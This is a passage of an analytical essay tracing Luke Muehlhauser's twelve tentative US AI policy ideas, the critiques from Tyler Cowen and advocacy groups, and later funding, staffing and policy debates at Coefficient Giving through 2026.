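In April 2023, less than two years after the essay, Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). He quoted his earlier statement that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would help, and wrote that much had changed since then. He now publicly supported twelve policies that he thought would, on balance, reduce existential risk from AI. Like the essay, the list gave his personal opinions.

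Muehlhauser thought the United States generally regulates too much and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. But he made an exception for a technology when half the experts on it see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of his ideas concerned "frontier" models, which he defined by how general their capabilities were or, more simply, by how much computing power went into training them. One possible threshold was the computing power that $1 billion could buy in 2023.

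| Purpose | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Control of chips | Require security features on the most advanced chips; track those chips and license large clusters of them |
| Control of models | Restrict exports of frontier models; track and license their development |
| Security and testing | Require extra protection against theft; require safety tests, some by an independent auditor |
| Research and cooperation | Fund certain kinds of alignment and evaluation research; fund defensive information security; let developers cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law |
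| Learning from harm | Require reports of certain incidents; clarify when developers are liable |
| Emergencies | Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly |

Several of these ideas depend on one another. A government cannot require tests of a model it does not know about, so Muehlhauser wanted to require developers to get a license for frontier models. A developer could avoid licensing by training on undeclared chips, so he also wanted officials to know where the advanced chips were. Security matters because someone who steals a licensed model is unlikely to follow the license's rules. Even paying customers might collect enough of a model's answers to train a smaller model that performs about as well, so he suggested some limits on their access.

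He left out laws that would help only by slowing AI down, such as one that stopped developers from relying on "fair use" when they train on copyrighted text. He thought being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period was more important than slowing it in 2023. A data center could, for example, have a power switch that works without a network, so that operators could shut it down in that period. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance today might still agree that someone should be able to stop a dangerous training run.

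### A change of mind about subsidies

A footnote shows that some of his views were still unsettled. In 2022, Muehlhauser had weakly favored American subsidies for chip factories and public funding for AI research. By April 2023, he weakly expected these policies to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though he said more analysis could change his mind again. He thought letting in more skilled workers might be an exception, because it moves talent between countries rather than creating more, but he was unsure about that too.

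A small change in one estimate can reverse a judgment like this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that subsidies produce 100 units of benefit by strengthening the American lead and 90 units of harm by leaving less time to prepare, for a net benefit of 10. If a new analysis raises the harm to 110 units, the subsidies do a net harm of 10. A funder with a high bar would not have supported them in either case, so the bar protects it from acting on weak opinions, though it offers less protection when the funder is confident and wrong.

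His new view of subsidies also depended on a partial answer to a question that had divided the field's veterans in 2021, whether faster progress raises or lowers existential risk, though he did not say that the veterans now agreed. He wrote that many experts opposed or supported each of the twelve ideas, that none had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them could turn out to be harmful. He explained little of his reasoning and said that the post should not convince anyone. Readers asked for a fuller case because they could not check the judgments behind the list.

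### Tyler Cowen's objections

A reader posted the economist Tyler Cowen's response under Muehlhauser's list. Cowen could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them leniently. He pointed out that new iPhones need regulatory consent, which has not held back progress much. His view of the licensing, security and testing rules depended on how strict they were and who made the decisions. But he opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm, and he thought security features on chips would lead to "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. He expected the chip features to drive activity underground; in 2016, Karnofsky had seen the same danger in early regulation. Cowen also complained that nobody had modeled the fears behind the proposals.

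Cowen asked whether he would still be able to bring in a computer from Mexico. Muehlhauser's proposal concerned cutting-edge chips, so it would not have covered an ordinary laptop. But a fixed threshold would cover more machines as chips improve, and officials may be slow to raise it. Muehlhauser did not say how they should update it.

Cowen also asked why someone so worried about AI would propose many regulations but not an end to government subsidies for it. Muehlhauser had turned against subsidies, but ending them was not one of the twelve ideas. If AI is dangerous enough to require licenses, the government could start by ending the subsidies that speed up its development. Muehlhauser could answer that he was less sure about the effect of subsidies than about that of licenses, but he had not published enough of his reasoning to show why.

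He also disclosed that he was on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares. He therefore had no direct financial stake in the company, but his role still mattered to readers because licenses and mandatory tests would affect Anthropic and its competitors differently. Anthropic would have to comply too, but an established developer can usually afford to do so more easily than a new competitor can.

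Six months later, in the question-and-answer session with Cotra and colleagues, someone asked whether the governance team would hire a person who disagreed with policies its grantees had promoted, such as strong restrictions on open-source AI. Muehlhauser said yes, noting that the grantees held contradictory opinions and that he "really did mean" the word "tentative" in his title. But he added that the team held some views more confidently than others, and that someone who rejected its whole approach without offering a persuasive alternative might not fit.

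### The cost of waiting to hire

In the same session, another participant asked why the foundation had not hired more people for its AI teams earlier. Muehlhauser answered that the governance team had been very unclear about its strategy for a few years. Its priorities changed quickly, and he had worried about hiring people into jobs that might disappear. He called the delay a mistake and wished the team had started to grow by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 he had so much to do that he felt forced to hire, and by October 2023 the enlarged team was still constantly turning down opportunities.

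This is a criticism of his response to the lack of strategic clarity, not a retraction of the diagnosis. That response also fits poorly with his 2021 advice to others to build skills and credibility that would be useful whichever goals later looked best. A grantmaker who learns how governments and AI companies work can also switch goals. Someone hired in 2021 would have had more than a year of experience when ChatGPT came out, and could have spent part of that time on the missing strategy research.

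His original worry was still reasonable from an employee's point of view, since someone who leaves a good job for one that soon ends bears most of the loss. A foundation with this much money could have reduced that risk with a guaranteed contract or generous severance pay.

### The case for advocacy

By 2025, critics thought the foundation was still too cautious. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts begun in May 2025 by the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate. It argued that the ratio should be reversed, because good ideas do not become law unless someone works to get them past political opposition.

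The fourth post cited Muehlhauser's 2021 essay as an example of the view that it was too early to push for policies. The author accepted that a new field needs some abstract research first, but thought researchers had largely completed it. The author thought it was clear enough by 2025 that AI companies should have to involve an outside party, such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model. The author also considered waiting risky, because even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working rules until October 2027. If advocates first had to spend three years building that support, the rules might not affect companies until 2030.

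The author put the cost of a strict version of these rules at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million a year for the government. On the other side was a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. Valuing each life at $1 million, that chance is worth

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

The comparison works only if the rules make a catastrophe less likely. If they were just as likely to raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points as to lower it by that much, the expected benefit would be zero, however cheap the rules were. So the argument depends mostly on the author's claim that the rules would not backfire. To support it, the author argued that companies were bluffing when they threatened to leave the country, that audits cost too little to drive competitors out of the market, and that modest rules would not lead the government to nationalize the industry.

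These replies answer the specific fears well, and they are more convincing for an audit than for a ban on large training runs. But Muehlhauser's 2020 worry applies even if no company moves, because rules that slow American developers could help less careful developers abroad. The author answered that moderate rules would widen the American lead by preventing technology from leaking to competitors. That seems plausible for rules about security, but less so for rules that delay a release.

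Funders may also prefer research because a failed project usually wastes only money, whereas a clumsy campaign can make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. The author thought that sensible advocates could avoid most of this harm with a little training, and that people become good at advocacy only by doing it.

The author also had a stake in the argument. Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund the Center for AI Policy, which suspended operations in 2025 for lack of money. Before publishing a later post about grantmakers' shortage of political experience, the author sent drafts to five large funders, including Open Philanthropy. Several people corrected factual errors, but the author reported that none explained how they judged political work without political experts on staff. Before the series appeared, an Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, had given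 a partial explanation, saying that the foundation was keen to support advocacy but had taken a while to hire people who could learn enough about the opportunities to fund them.

California and New York have since passed laws that require incident reporting, one of the twelve ideas. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. This does not show that Muehlhauser's list influenced either law, because he had said that none of the ideas were original to him, and incident reporting was already normal in industries such as aviation. Incident reporting is also among his milder proposals, since it does not let officials stop a training run.

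### More money and too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The increase was apparently faster than the foundation had expected. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff wanted to spend time creating organizations that could use more money later.

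The foundation has not published a separate total for governance. According to the letter, $46 million went to technical safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the larger totals include these amounts, the remainder grew 59%, from $122 million to $194 million, while technical safety funding more than tripled. But the remainder includes security and training programs, and the foundation did not make clear whether it also includes all policy grants.

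One large grant close to the governance program's original purpose went to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Muehlhauser and his colleague Catherine Brewer recommended a $68 million renewal over three years, which is more than double what the foundation gave Epoch over the previous four years and more than the $55 million that launched CSET in 2019. Better data on AI progress is useful to people with very different goals, so a funder can support it without first deciding whose goals are right.

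The foundation now describes staff time as the main limit on its work in this area. In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. After two and a half years on Muehlhauser's team, Hazell wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that proposals that were plausibly good enough waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

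Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found this hard to believe. He could name five organizations that could each do good with another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports AI safety, brings in temporary grantmakers who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving needed so many more experienced people.

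Muehlhauser replied that an organization may be able to use more money and still fall below the foundation's bar. Other organizations were waiting for staff to review them, or wanted to depend less on a single funder. He also wrote that probably most of the new staff time on his team would go into working out strategy, identifying gaps and finding people to start organizations that could fill them. This takes far more time per dollar than choosing among applications. The staff shortage is therefore partly a shortage of people to decide what the foundation should fund. Deciding what to fund was the central problem of the 2021 essay, but Muehlhauser now hires people to work on it instead of waiting for a clearer strategy first.

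Hazell gave some reason to expect this to help. He wrote that even after a decade of grantmaking, there were a surprising number of important areas that few people had examined closely, and that a week or so of shallow investigation could turn up exciting opportunities. This supports weeatquince's 2021 complaint that hardly anyone had tried to do the work.

On January 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals*, which had invited anyone to apply for AI governance grants in six areas, so that staff could spend more time looking for critical gaps themselves. The call still listed improving the field's "strategic clarity" as an aim for research, and reviewers asked whether applicants had thought about how their projects could do harm. With the call closed, the foundation relies more on its own staff to notice what is missing, and outsiders have one fewer way to bring them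 ideas they haven't considered.

The foundation also divided Muehlhauser's job. Caleb Watney took over US AI policy in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science, immigration and AI. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy", though it may still make some grants in the United States. Watney's background partly answers the complaint that funders lacked political experience. The change also left Muehlhauser with international policy, although in 2023 he had limited his twelve ideas to the United States partly because, he said, he knew much less about politics elsewhere.

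### Which goals remain in dispute

In a March 2026 letter, the chief executive conceded that talent and strategic clarity had both been bottlenecks "at first" in the foundation's AI work, but added that the foundation still had no single theory of how to make AI go well. It was spreading its money across work that seemed useful in many possible futures, much as Karnofsky had recommended in 2016.

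One reason it might not want to choose is that specific policies could do either good or harm. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, wrote of "significant sign-uncertainty" about measures that strengthen the United States against China, such as export controls on AI chips. Marsh thought the best outcome would be an agreement between the two countries to slow down. If China is reluctant, a stronger American position could persuade it to negotiate. But if both countries already want an agreement, making a race less risky for the United States could reduce American interest in an agreement. Controls also encourage smuggling, which makes it harder to track who has which chips, and they push China to build its own chip industry. Opinions within AI Futures differed. Muehlhauser had also seen arguments on both sides in 2023, though he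 noted that controls on chipmaking equipment help keep the supply chain in a few places, where governments could later regulate it.

Even protection against theft, one of the less divisive goals, has possible drawbacks. Marsh expected that data centers able to withstand foreign intelligence services would make the theft of model weights much less likely. But they could also hide dangerous progress from outsiders. And a company that expects rivals to steal its models has less reason to race ahead, so better security could speed up competition. Muehlhauser's list included strict security requirements for frontier models but didn't discuss these effects.

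Marsh was more confident that the US government should learn more about advanced AI, and proposed a joint committee of Congress to investigate it. In 2021, Muehlhauser had reported that some experts thought better-informed governments could do harm. Marsh also acknowledged that better-informed officials might pass bad regulation or use their expertise to concentrate power, but considered this risk minor.

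The other proposals Marsh felt comfortable with were a registry of AI chips and a plan for converting data centers so that they could run approved models but not train new ones. The registry closely resembles Muehlhauser's 2023 proposal to track advanced chips. They differed more about international agreements. Muehlhauser had not yet seen a proposal for a new agreement that he expected to be both feasible and effective, and thought the United States should act first and then persuade other countries to join. Marsh wanted the United States to start planning immediately for a narrow agreement with China, because the growing number of chips would make any agreement harder to verify. By May 2026, Muehlhauser included technology for verifying such agreements among his examples of projects that someone needed to start.
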